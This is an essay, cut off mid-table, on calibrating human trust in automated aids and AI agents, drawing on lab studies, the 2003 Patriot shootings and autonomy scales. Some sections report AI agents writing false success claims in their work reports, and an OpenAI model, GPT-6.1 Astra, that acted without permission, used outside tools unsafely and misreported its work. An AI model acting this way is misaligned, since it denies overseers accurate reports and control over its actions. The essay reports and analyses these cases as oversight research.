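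Even an operator who believes a system's stated reliability can do little with that figure in a particular case. Suppose an operator working alone is right 80% of the time and can't tell which of their own answers are doubtful. They do best to always ignore an aid that is right 75% of the time and always follow one that is right 85% of the time. A manager can use the figure to decide whether the operator or the aid should do the task, but no one can use it to catch a mistake. The figure also has to fit the decision, because an alarm that is right in 95% of all cases can still be wrong most of the times it sounds.

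Operators usually have some sense of which cases are hard, so they could combine their judgement with the aid's and do better than either alone, but they tend not to do this well. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved performance, but the researchers note that in recent studies people with an aid fell well short of the best possible results.

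### Explaining why errors occur

Explaining why a system makes errors can restore trust in it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After watching it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had learned why it might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

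The explanation therefore changed both attitude and behaviour, but only in one direction. Operators can know why an aid makes errors without knowing how often it makes them, so an explanation can make a bad aid seem as well understood as a good one. It improves their judgement only if it helps them identify the cases where the aid is likely to be wrong. For example, an operator who knows that an aid mistakes shaded bushes for people can discount its advice on slides with a lot of shade and accept it on the others.

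### Showing the system's reasoning

Designers can also show how a system reached each recommendation, which researchers call transparency. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested this in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* with 131 Australian undergraduates and 200 simulated missions. In each mission, the students had 25 seconds to choose between two uninhabited vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, which the weather and other conditions could change. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. After choosing, the students learned which vehicle was correct.

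For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave each criterion. For the other half, it also showed the aid's scores for both vehicles and the conditions the aid had taken into account. The aid's errors came from overlooking a condition or miscalculating its effect, so a student could find them by comparing the fuller display with the map. In 10% of the missions where its advice was right, the aid made a harmless error of the same kind, so finding a mistake was not enough reason to reject the advice.

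| | Sparse display | Fuller display | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% | 0.34 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | Not significant |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 | 0.16 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 0.09 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.07 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.05 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 61.1 | 0.05 |

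The effect size is partial eta squared, the share of variation that the display accounts for after setting aside what other factors explain. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. Sensitivity measures how well students could tell the better vehicle from the worse one, and is zero for someone who guesses. (The published summary of averages swaps the two figures for correct advice accepted, but the detailed results and the text agree with the order given here.)

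The fuller display mostly reduced disuse. Over 100 missions, students accepted about four more of the 75 correct recommendations but still rejected only about 18 of the 25 wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from about 82% to 86%. They had been right about 83% of the time in 20 practice missions without the aid, so the aid with the sparse display may have added nothing. They also became more inclined to agree with the aid (effect size 0.18). Trust rose slightly, although the aid was equally reliable throughout. The researchers did not ask students to estimate the aid's accuracy, so the rise could reflect higher perceived reliability or wider confidence in the system.

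*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment that also varied the aid's reliability. Participants used an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable, with medium or high transparency. More transparency eliminated the extra disuse of the less reliable aid, but not the extra misuse of the more reliable one. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people using the more reliable aid may not have looked at the display closely enough to check its advice, which would mean that transparency helps least when operators have already stopped checking.

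Both experiments used simplified missions, and the students in the first had no other task. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies with experts, for example in nuclear control rooms, have generally found benefits too. But they advise care where decisions are urgent, as in ship navigation.

### Stating confidence case by case

A statement of a system's confidence is quicker to read than its reasoning. In the vehicle experiment, 67 of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They learned in training that these phrases meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the aid was right that often. These students did no better than the others on any measure, and the statements of confidence did not make the fuller display more useful.

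The students rejected 74% of wrong advice when the aid was described as somewhat confident, compared with 64% when it was described as highly confident. But they also accepted less of the correct advice at the lower confidence level, 87% compared with 91%. Lower stated confidence made them more sceptical of all the advice but no better at telling which of it was wrong.

The students also had little to gain from accepting more of the aid's highly confident advice. Always accepting it would have made them right 90% of the time, and they were already right about 88% of the time. When the aid was somewhat confident, they were right about 82% of the time, far more often than the aid. Accepting all the highly confident advice and checking the rest as before would have raised a student's overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

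McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft found a clearer benefit. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who saw only its overall reliability. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting that advice. Many reported doing so, which meant they also rejected it when it was right.

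A system's stated confidence is useful when it changes what the operator should do. An operator who is right 80% of the time should treat advice given with 90% confidence differently from advice given with 60%, but should follow advice given with either 95% or 85%. Its usefulness also depends on how much time the operator has to check. Graded alarms, which indicate how likely a danger is, have helped people who had less time to check because they were also doing a second task.

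To be useful, stated confidence must also match accuracy. Suppose the hospital's drone reports 90% confidence in a safe landing before every windy flight, but lands safely on only 70% of them. Each failed landing loses a sample, which costs the hospital $1,000, and sending a car costs $150 more than flying. At the reported 90%, the expected loss is $100 per flight, so flying looks cheaper, but the actual expected loss is $300, so the car is cheaper. Over 100 deliveries, a technician who reasons correctly from the reported 90% will lose about 30 samples, worth $30,000, to save $15,000 on cars.

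A technician who sees the results can discover the mismatch. In 20 windy flights, they would expect two failures and see about six. A drone that was right 90% of the time would have only about a 1% chance of failing six or more times in 20 flights. Once the technician knows that "90%" means 70%, they can correct for it, as an operator can for a flow meter that always reads 5% too high.

A system's confidence has to match its accuracy on average, but it also has to be higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. If a system reports 75% confidence in every answer and is right 75% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives the operator only an overall reliability figure.

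A system may also give an answer with high confidence in conditions that are new to it. The display in the skin-lesion study included a separate reliability score, which was low when an image was unlike those used to train the AI. In one example, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and the reliability score was 11. A similar score could warn a technician that a drone has never landed in snow, which would inform their confidence in the system without changing its record. Ventura and colleagues showed the score to every participant, so their study can't show whether it helped.

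### Training with failures included

Operators seldom see a rare failure during ordinary practice. If a drone misses its landing pad once in 1,000 flights, a trainee who supervises 50 flights has about a 5% chance of seeing a miss. A simulator can produce the failure on demand, so the trainee can learn to recognise it and recover from it. But a trainee who sees five misses in 50 simulated flights may conclude that the drone misses on 10% of real flights. Trainers therefore need to teach what a failure looks like and, separately, how often it happens.

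There is little evidence on how such training affects trust. The closest test in the skin-lesion study varied the examples participants saw before starting. One group saw two predictions the AI made with particularly high confidence, another saw two made with particularly low confidence, and a third saw one of each. Ventura and colleagues found no significant differences in trust or calibration between the groups, and concluded that information given in advance matters less than the cases people encounter while using the system.

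This is a weak test of training with failures. There were only two examples, participants just looked at them, and an unconfident prediction may still be right. An operator who has taken over from a failing autopilot in a simulator has practised a response, which could change their behaviour even if their trust stayed the same.

### Reports that AI agents write about their own work

A coding agent often ends a task by giving the programmer a short message describing what it did. In older automation, designers decided what a display would show and connected it to instruments or logs. An AI agent generates its report as text, the same way it generates its plan, so the report can be wrong even if the log of its actions is complete.

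In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such reports with logs from real programming work. They started with 5,851 sessions from the SWE-chat collection and could compare the two in 5,115. They used a language model to divide each report into claims, then matched each claim to at most one action, such as reading a file or running a command. On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions.

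This figure mostly reflects how short the reports were. The median report made four claims, and the median session had 59 actions. If each claim can match only one action, four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions. A report that an agent had updated a file would count as covering one action even if the agent had edited that file ten times. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call their measure conservative because the model that matched difficult claims was too generous to the agents. That is true of the model, but the limit of one action per claim biases the figure against the agents.

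Their second measure has a similar problem. They asked a model to reconstruct each log from the report alone, and its median score was 0.14 out of 1. But a reconstruction that listed only four of 59 actions would score about 0.13 even if all four were right.

False claims in an agent's reports matter more to an operator than missing details. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files without running them. Another stated that the agent had uploaded its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no upload. The study doesn't establish how common such claims are. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63, but they had sampled only claims that simple matching rules could not settle. A model classified 35% of all claims as unsupported, but it agreed with the hand check on only 56% of the sample,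 so the researchers draw no conclusion from that estimate.

They also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). If this holds up, reports are most misleading when operators most need them. However, the researchers classified the steps in plans and reports by their wording, and the actions in logs by the tools and commands used. If a command was misclassified, even an accurate report would match the plan but not the log. The sessions involved only coding agents, and 83% came from Claude Code.

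Even so, the examples show why operators shouldn't estimate an agent's reliability from its own reports. Suppose an agent completes 80 tasks out of 100 but reports completing 95. An operator who reads only the reports will put its reliability at 95% and become more confident in that figure with each further report. Comparing the report with the agent's plan is a poor check because the agent wrote both. The Royal Majesty's officers had a similar problem when they relied on an alarm that compared two positions calculated from the same speed and compass readings.

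A short report isn't a useful warning either, because reports covered only about 1.6 percentage points less of the log in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code. Operators need some evidence not written by the agent, such as the log or a test they run themselves. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software could flag any claim of success if the log shows no action that verified it. This would save operators from reading whole logs, which other researchers have found cumbersome.

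### Is calibration the right aim?

All of these aids are meant to improve calibration, the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust between people and autonomous systems, argues that designers should calibrate behaviour rather than trust, because nobody can measure trust objectively. It cites a study in which feedback about performance raised people's reported trust without a matching change in how they used the system. The vehicle experiment gives this argument some support, since the fuller display raised trust but did not reduce misuse.

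But behaviour that is right today may be wrong after the system changes. An operator who has learned to accept all high-confidence advice will keep doing so after a software update makes that advice worse, while one who understands why the advice was good has a reason to reconsider. The survey also accepts that designers have to influence trust to change behaviour, so the dispute is more about how to judge success than about what designers should do.

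*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) proposes "healthy distrust" as a separate aim alongside appropriate trust. The hospital's technician might need both, trusting the drone on clear evenings and distrusting it in snow. But calibration can account for this without treating distrust as a separate attitude, as long as researchers measure the technician's trust separately for each kind of weather.

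Scores for trust and capability may not be comparable. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that compared a user's trust score with the AI's benchmark score and tried to correct any difference. The system classed every session as "under-trust" before the user and the AI had exchanged any messages. The benchmark measured general capability instead of capability on the user's task, so the supposed lack of trust came from the measurement. The system also had no effective way to reduce excessive trust. *CRiDiT* concludes that designers should work with the evidence behind the scores instead of the scores.

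Benk and Sokol object more broadly that calibration is too narrow an aim when people don't yet know what they are deciding. They distinguish choosing an option, choosing a way to decide, and working out which goals and options matter. Relying on an AI is only one way to decide, alongside others such as following a rule or taking small steps. An AI may even change what its user wants, and with it the standard by which researchers judge the AI's advice. Calibration can't reveal these problems because it requires a question with a correct answer.

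They accept that their alternative, judging how well someone made a decision instead of how it turned out, is hard to apply. Most people would find it absurd to call a hiker's choice of path successful if the hiker was injured on it, even if the hiker had reasoned carefully.

Even so, many decisions contain smaller questions that have a correct answer. The hiker needs to know whether the AI is right about which path is shorter, even though that doesn't settle which path to take. Beltrão and colleagues want researchers to stop aiming only to make people trust a system more, and calibration is a better aim. Calibration gives operators accurate beliefs about what a system can do and leaves them to decide what they need from it. A technician who knows how often the drone lands safely in snow must still decide whether the sample has to travel tonight.

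## What do cases from military service and AI development show?

A single case can show that something is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. People also choose cases by their outcomes, so crews who trusted the same system on the same day and were right are left out. Still, cases include much that simulated plants and cockpits lack, such as lives at risk and an organisation that trains operators and tells them what to believe about their equipment.

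### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot, an air-defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. They also fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, so crews who believed Patriot was good at stopping missiles were right.

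In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system designed to fight a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, recalls that the Army first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for people to control each step.

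The Tornado was the first aircraft lost. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed crews to fire at such missiles in self-defence. After the loss, commanders ordered units to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

A Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 under this new procedure. The system reported a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant this as a preparation, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

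By then, commanders had become more cautious and had added a human check, but the check failed because a key person misunderstood what his order would do. Lower trust in Patriot's classifications would not have corrected his misunderstanding. He needed to know how the system worked. Such knowledge is one basis for confidence in the system, and Patriot's record of interceptions could not provide it.

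In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) says that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but in a later account he says that radar interference created a track where there was no missile. In that account, the interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found the aircraft instead. If the later account is right, counting how often Patriot misclassifies aircraft would have missed this kind of failure.

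Patriot's apparent reliability also depends on whether one counts sorties or engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, and Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,500 of them. But US units made only 11 engagements, and two of those, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. A crew that knew only the first figure might let the system fire by itself, but probably would not if it knew the second. Because friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, even a low error rate per flight can mean that a large share of engagements are mistakes, as with alarms for rare dangers.

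Neither figure is a precise error rate. Many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, and several batteries may have tracked the same aircraft. With only 11 engagements, the 18% is compatible with a long-run rate between about 2% and 52%.

Two other protections were weak. Patriot sends aircraft a coded signal that friendly ones are meant to answer, but the Defense Science Board found that this identification system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Because communication links were poor, a battery often could not compare its picture with those of other radars. Operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. With both protections weak, an operator who doubted an icon had few independent sources to check it against.

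The crews' beliefs about Patriot's reliability came largely from the Army. Few of them can have seen a real engagement, because the Gulf War had ended 12 years earlier. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but that this information was not included in operators' training or procedures. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Quoting the inquiries, he writes that the prevailing culture stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

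The way operators were trained made errors harder to catch. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles since the early 1990s, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for teaching rote drills instead of judgement. The Army had also reduced training after the Gulf War and often put inexperienced people in key positions.

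Hawley and the general who commissioned his study attributed the shootings partly to excessive trust, or automation bias. This is plausible, but nobody had measured the crews' trust beforehand. Someone drilled to react quickly may follow the drill without having a strong opinion of the machine, and Hawley writes that the crews did what they had been trained to do. If the drill was the main cause, telling crews about the misclassifications would have changed little unless the Army had also changed the drill. The Defense Science Board cautions that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

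Hawley also had a stake in the explanation, since he had warned the Army in 1992 about using Patriot in automatic mode. The warning counts in the explanation's favour because he made it 11 years before the shootings. But he claims only that researchers can predict the kinds of error automation will produce, and says they are poor at predicting how many errors will occur or when.

The inquiries disagreed about individual blame. The Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order before the F/A-18 was hit, because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight and considers the reprimand unwarranted.

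After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, forbade units to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain that permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. If more had come, units could have been harmed because the Air Force had responded to overreliance on the system by restricting its use too much. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, but acknowledged that defending against a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system.

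By 2017, the Army had added oversight of decisions to fire, included similar incidents in training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that the Army had not substantially lengthened training. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

### The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system

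Operators can gain confidence in a system that takes control away from them. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with software that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the software calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and hands control back to the pilot. The software takes almost complete control only for this purpose and only for a few seconds, and the pilot can override it.

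Pilots feared nuisance activations, in which the system would take control when they were in no danger. F-16 pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so an unnecessary pull-up could ruin an attack or put the aircraft somewhere more dangerous. The designers made preventing collisions a lower priority than not harming or impeding the pilot. They had the system wait until the last moment, after a pilot who had noticed the danger would normally have pulled up.

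Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots about the system in its first years of service. The pilots generally trusted it, partly because it had saved other pilots' lives, but remained somewhat sceptical. Most pilots would never need a rescue, so their confidence had to come largely from other people's experience and from knowing what the system was for.

The system has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in hard turns. These cases are good evidence that it can do its job, but calculating its success rate would also require a count of the collisions it failed to prevent. A count of nuisance activations is needed too, because such activations could lead pilots to switch the system off.

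Its success does not mean that operators should accept automatic control in general. Mountains are fixed and undisguised, and an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm, whereas an unnecessary Patriot launch can kill an aircrew.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A system can become better at its tasks while becoming worse at staying within its limits. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an AI model it had planned to release in October. Most of the public information comes from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of that interview, the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing demanding tasks without human help.

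GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether a model does what people want. It carried out tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and had not done. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or telling users about its work (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

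Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing "laziness", in which it gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. The two goals can conflict because a model may mistake a limit for an ordinary obstacle. An agent that can't open a database might have the wrong file name and should keep trying, or it might lack permission and should stop and ask.

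A measure of competence can hide the fact that an agent exceeds its permissions. In an invented example, two agents each receive 100 tasks, 20 of which require access that the user has not granted. Both agents finish 76 of the other 80. The first stops and asks about the 20 that require access, while the second finishes 15 of them by using access it was not given. If testers count only finished tasks, the first agent scores 76 and the second scores 91. A user who trusts the agents according to those scores will give more freedom to the one that exceeded its permissions on 15 tasks.

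Testers could find the difference by counting unauthorised actions separately. Users would have more trouble finding it, especially if the agent left those actions out of its reports. GPT-6.1 Astra's two faults would therefore have made each other worse. OpenAI had also designed it to work with less supervision, so users would have had fewer chances to notice either fault.

The operators in this case were OpenAI's testers, since the public never used the model. They apparently rated its competence highly, and with good reason, but the company still was not confident enough to release it. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

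It's unclear from the published accounts how often the model exceeded its authority, so nobody outside OpenAI can judge how serious the problem was. OpenAI also had reason to want to look cautious, because there had been incidents with its models all summer and its developer conference was a day away. But withholding a more capable model has a commercial cost, so the company is unlikely to have invented the problem.

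GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI used for comparison, has not always stayed within limits either. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Doing worse than GPT-6 Astra on such tests is therefore a poor result, but matching it would not have shown that the new model was safe.

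Mint also reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during training, although it was supposed to work offline. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Supervisors who are confident they will notice a violation may still be unable to end it quickly.

OpenAI said that it expects its future models to be even more capable and that it would concentrate on making them safer. A spokesperson said that more models would come out soon.

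### What soldiers report about autonomous weapons

The US Army has tried to measure how soldiers' trust in armed autonomous systems develops, but it has not yet published results that show this. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes data collected from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game to exercises with live ammunition. The systems included armed drones and a four-legged robot carrying a gun. At several events, soldiers completed questionnaires before training, after training and after using the equipment, so the data could eventually show how experience changed their trust.

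The researchers wrote new questions because they thought existing questionnaires missed what matters in battle. They asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. They then looked for groups of questions that soldiers tended to answer similarly. One group concerned whether the system worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and another how it compared with a soldier.

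These groups resemble the distinction between trust in reliability and confidence in the system. A soldier might think a drone usually finds its target and still consider it dangerous to have nearby. But the fourth group made little sense, because its questions expressed trust but counted against the overall measure. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, and blamed some confusing questions. The analysis also included only 67 participants across three events, too few for much confidence in the groupings.

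Soldiers had reasons to doubt the equipment. One live exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it managed to adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. In the drone exercise, the researchers had split 18 soldiers into three groups, which had different levels of success. Comparing those groups would show whether trust followed performance, but the published account gives no trust scores for any group.

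Other evidence from military users is sparse. In *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a review from King's College London, Krause (2021) calls trust among the armed forces a "considerably under-researched field". Krause describes a survey in which Australian officer cadets rated 13 possible influences on their willingness to work with autonomous systems. Worries about safety and accurate targeting reduced their trust, while lower operating costs mattered little. The survey asked about autonomous systems in general, and the cadets' opinions might change with experience of a particular one.

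In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) suggest one reason for the gap. They found that few US military research programmes on AI or autonomy directly studied trust between people and machines. Most tried to increase trust by improving the equipment, for instance by making it more reliable or more explainable. Konaev and colleagues define trust as confidence in a system's conclusions and its ability to perform its tasks, which is close to trust in reliability. But they argue that better technology will not be enough, because people's attitudes and working conditions also affect trust.

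### Trust in commanders, institutions and suppliers

Operators seldom test a military system themselves, so they must rely on the people who chose, built and approved it. Krause notes that trust in a system depends partly on trust in its owner, its inventor and the organisation that issues it. According to the same review, Britain's Ministry of Defence expects trust to come from understanding the technology, being able to predict it, becoming familiar with it and knowing the context of its use. The Patriot shootings are a reason for caution about familiarity, because the Army had been using that system for almost 20 years.

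In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) divide trust in military AI into five parts: trust in the decision to use it, its data, the way it processes them, its outputs, and the organisation around it. They consider trust in the organisation the hardest to achieve and arguably the most important. For example, a commander may trust a system's output but work in a headquarters whose procedures are too slow to act on it.

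Balis and O'Neill treat the five parts as multiplicative, so a complete lack of trust in any one reduces the total to zero. If each part scored 0.9 out of 1, the total would be about 0.59. Lowering one part to 0.5 would reduce it to about 0.33. The idea that one weak part can undermine the rest is sensible, but they offer no measurements to support multiplying the parts. Officers may also use a system they distrust in one respect because they have been ordered to, so the total would not necessarily predict reliance.

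They also describe "transitive trust", in which users trust a system because they trust the people who made it. They say British officers have high confidence in their AI decision-support tools, partly because the tools are fairly simple and partly because the small group of users includes the tools' developers or people who know them. This kind of trust will weaken as more people use AI made by strangers. Krause likewise expects much of the new technology to come from companies that have never worked with the Ministry of Defence.

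A French example shows how someone's willingness to take a risk can restore confidence. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the packing. The Army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen machine-packed parachute. A retired French colonel told Balis and O'Neill that this helped restore the soldiers' confidence.

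One safe jump is almost no evidence of reliability, but it shows that the supervisor, who presumably knows the machine best, is willing to risk their own life on it. The rule also gives the supervisor a strong reason to keep the machine in good order. The soldiers therefore gained a reason for confidence that depended little on the machine's record. That reason is only as strong as the supervisor's knowledge, though, since a supervisor could be willing to jump and still be wrong about the machine.

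People who trust an institution do not automatically trust its machines. Krause cites a 2019 survey in which 74% of the British public had complete or fair confidence that the armed forces acted in the public interest. In a poll published in 2021, 56% of people in Britain opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Both polls were of the general public, and soldiers may think differently.

Balis and O'Neill's paper is mainly about how to help the military adopt AI. It builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a company that sells technology to armed forces and so has an interest in how much its customers trust it. But Balis and O'Neill also warn against "trust and forget", and suggest that someone should keep checking whether an AI system still deserves trust, as engineers keep checking that an aircraft is fit to fly. Such checks help operators only if the organisation tells them what it finds, which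 the US Army failed to do with Patriot's classification errors.

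## How much control should be delegated?

An organisation should base how much authority it gives a system on evidence of how often the system fails, how often its supervisors catch the failures, and how serious they are. Within that limit, operators should be free to take back control when they know something about the situation that the evidence leaves out, because the evidence comes from past conditions and often only the operator can see the present ones. Trust alone is a poor basis for granting authority. The Patriot crews, for example, trusted their system without knowing what its tests had found.

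### Scales of delegated control

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from doing a job by hand to leaving it entirely to a machine, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. The table applies a later wording of their scale to a hospital drone that needs a route around a storm.

| Level | What the computer does |
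|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the technician plans and flies the route |
| 2 | Lists all the possible routes |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one route |
| 5 | Flies the recommended route if the technician approves |
| 6 | Flies it unless the technician vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Flies it, then informs the technician |
| 8 | Flies it and informs the technician only if asked |
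| 9 | Flies it and informs the technician only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Chooses and flies the route without involving the technician |

If the technician does nothing, the drone stays on the ground at level 5 but takes off at level 6. Patriot's semi-automatic mode corresponds roughly to level 5 and its automatic mode to level 6.

Levels 7 to 9 give the computer the same authority to act and differ only in how much the operator finds out. The scale therefore combines authority and feedback, which a designer could set separately. It also gives one number to a job that may have several parts. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divides a job into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The drone might measure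 the wind and predict the storm's path without help, recommend a route for the technician to approve, and then fly it automatically.

They advised designers to consider first how a proposed level of automation would affect the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be.

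Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed a scale for AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define its five levels by the role left to the user:

- An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help when needed.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and either can take over.
- A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver responds only when the agent is blocked or needs permission for something risky.
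- An observer watches and can stop the agent, but has no other part in the work.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A coding agent can be set to request permission before every command or to run without it, however capable it is. The researchers also suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. "Operator" has a narrower meaning in this scale than in supervisory control generally.

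A system's autonomy can be badly matched to its capability. Krause describes this problem using work by Bradshaw and colleagues, who distinguish what a system can do unaided from how free it is to direct itself. Giving a system more freedom than it can handle competently invites overtrust, while giving it too little leaves it underused. The authority delegated to a system should therefore match its competence, which someone has to judge.

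### Should authority follow trust or evidence?

The best argument for letting operators' trust determine how much control to delegate is that operators have local knowledge. A technician may know something that no test report contains, for example that someone knocked the drone's camera this morning or that a crane has gone up beside the landing pad. Delegation also depends on operators' cooperation. Those who don't want a system in charge may switch it off when nobody is watching, as at the plant Bainbridge described, so the system may not actually have the authority it was given.

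However, operators can differ widely in how much they trust the same system. If authority followed trust, whether a drone needed permission to land could depend on which technician was on duty. Trust also depends on things that have little to do with the system's competence, such as an explanation that makes an unreliable automated aid's errors seem understandable.

A single operator also sees too few tasks to judge how common rare failures are. If a system fails on 5% of unfamiliar tasks, an operator who watches it do five of them has a 77% chance of seeing no failures. An organisation that pools the records of 100 such operators has 500 tasks to examine and should find about 25 failures. It can also publish the figures so others can check them.

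Evidence can also be flawed. It may describe an older version of the software, come from a supplier trying to sell the system, or include completed tasks but leave out unauthorised actions. Tests without failures are evidence of reliability only in similar conditions, as with the drone's 300 summer landings. Evidence is hardest to collect for unfamiliar situations because each kind is rare.

Using both evidence and the operator's judgment works better than relying on only one. Evidence can set the maximum authority the system is given, which the operator can lower for the task at hand but not raise. This lets the technician who knows about the crane land the drone by hand, and it stops a technician from sending the drone into snow because it performed well all summer.

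Taking control back is not always the safe choice, though the rule assumes it is. A fighter pilot who has lost consciousness can't fly by hand, and a technician landing a drone in fog may see less than its radar detects. An operator's local knowledge may also show that a system deserves more authority than the tests support, and the operator should then be able to ask for a higher limit and have the claim tested. Reports from operators who took control back are also useful, because they show testers which conditions to examine next.

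### A worked example

The right amount of control depends on the supervisor as well as the system, as an invented example shows. A hospital's supply office can fill orders from the wards by hand, have a system fill them while a clerk checks, or let the system work alone. Filling an order by hand costs $6, and for now the clerks are assumed to make no mistakes doing it. The system gets 1% of routine orders wrong and 5% of unfamiliar ones, such as a ward's first order for a new kind of catheter. Checking an order costs $1.50. An error costs $20 if the clerk catches it and $300 if not.

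If the clerk catches 70% of errors, the average error costs 0.7 × $20 + 0.3 × $300, or $104. A checked routine order therefore costs $1.50 + 0.01 × $104 on average, or $2.54. The same method gives the other figures.

| Average cost per order | Routine | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
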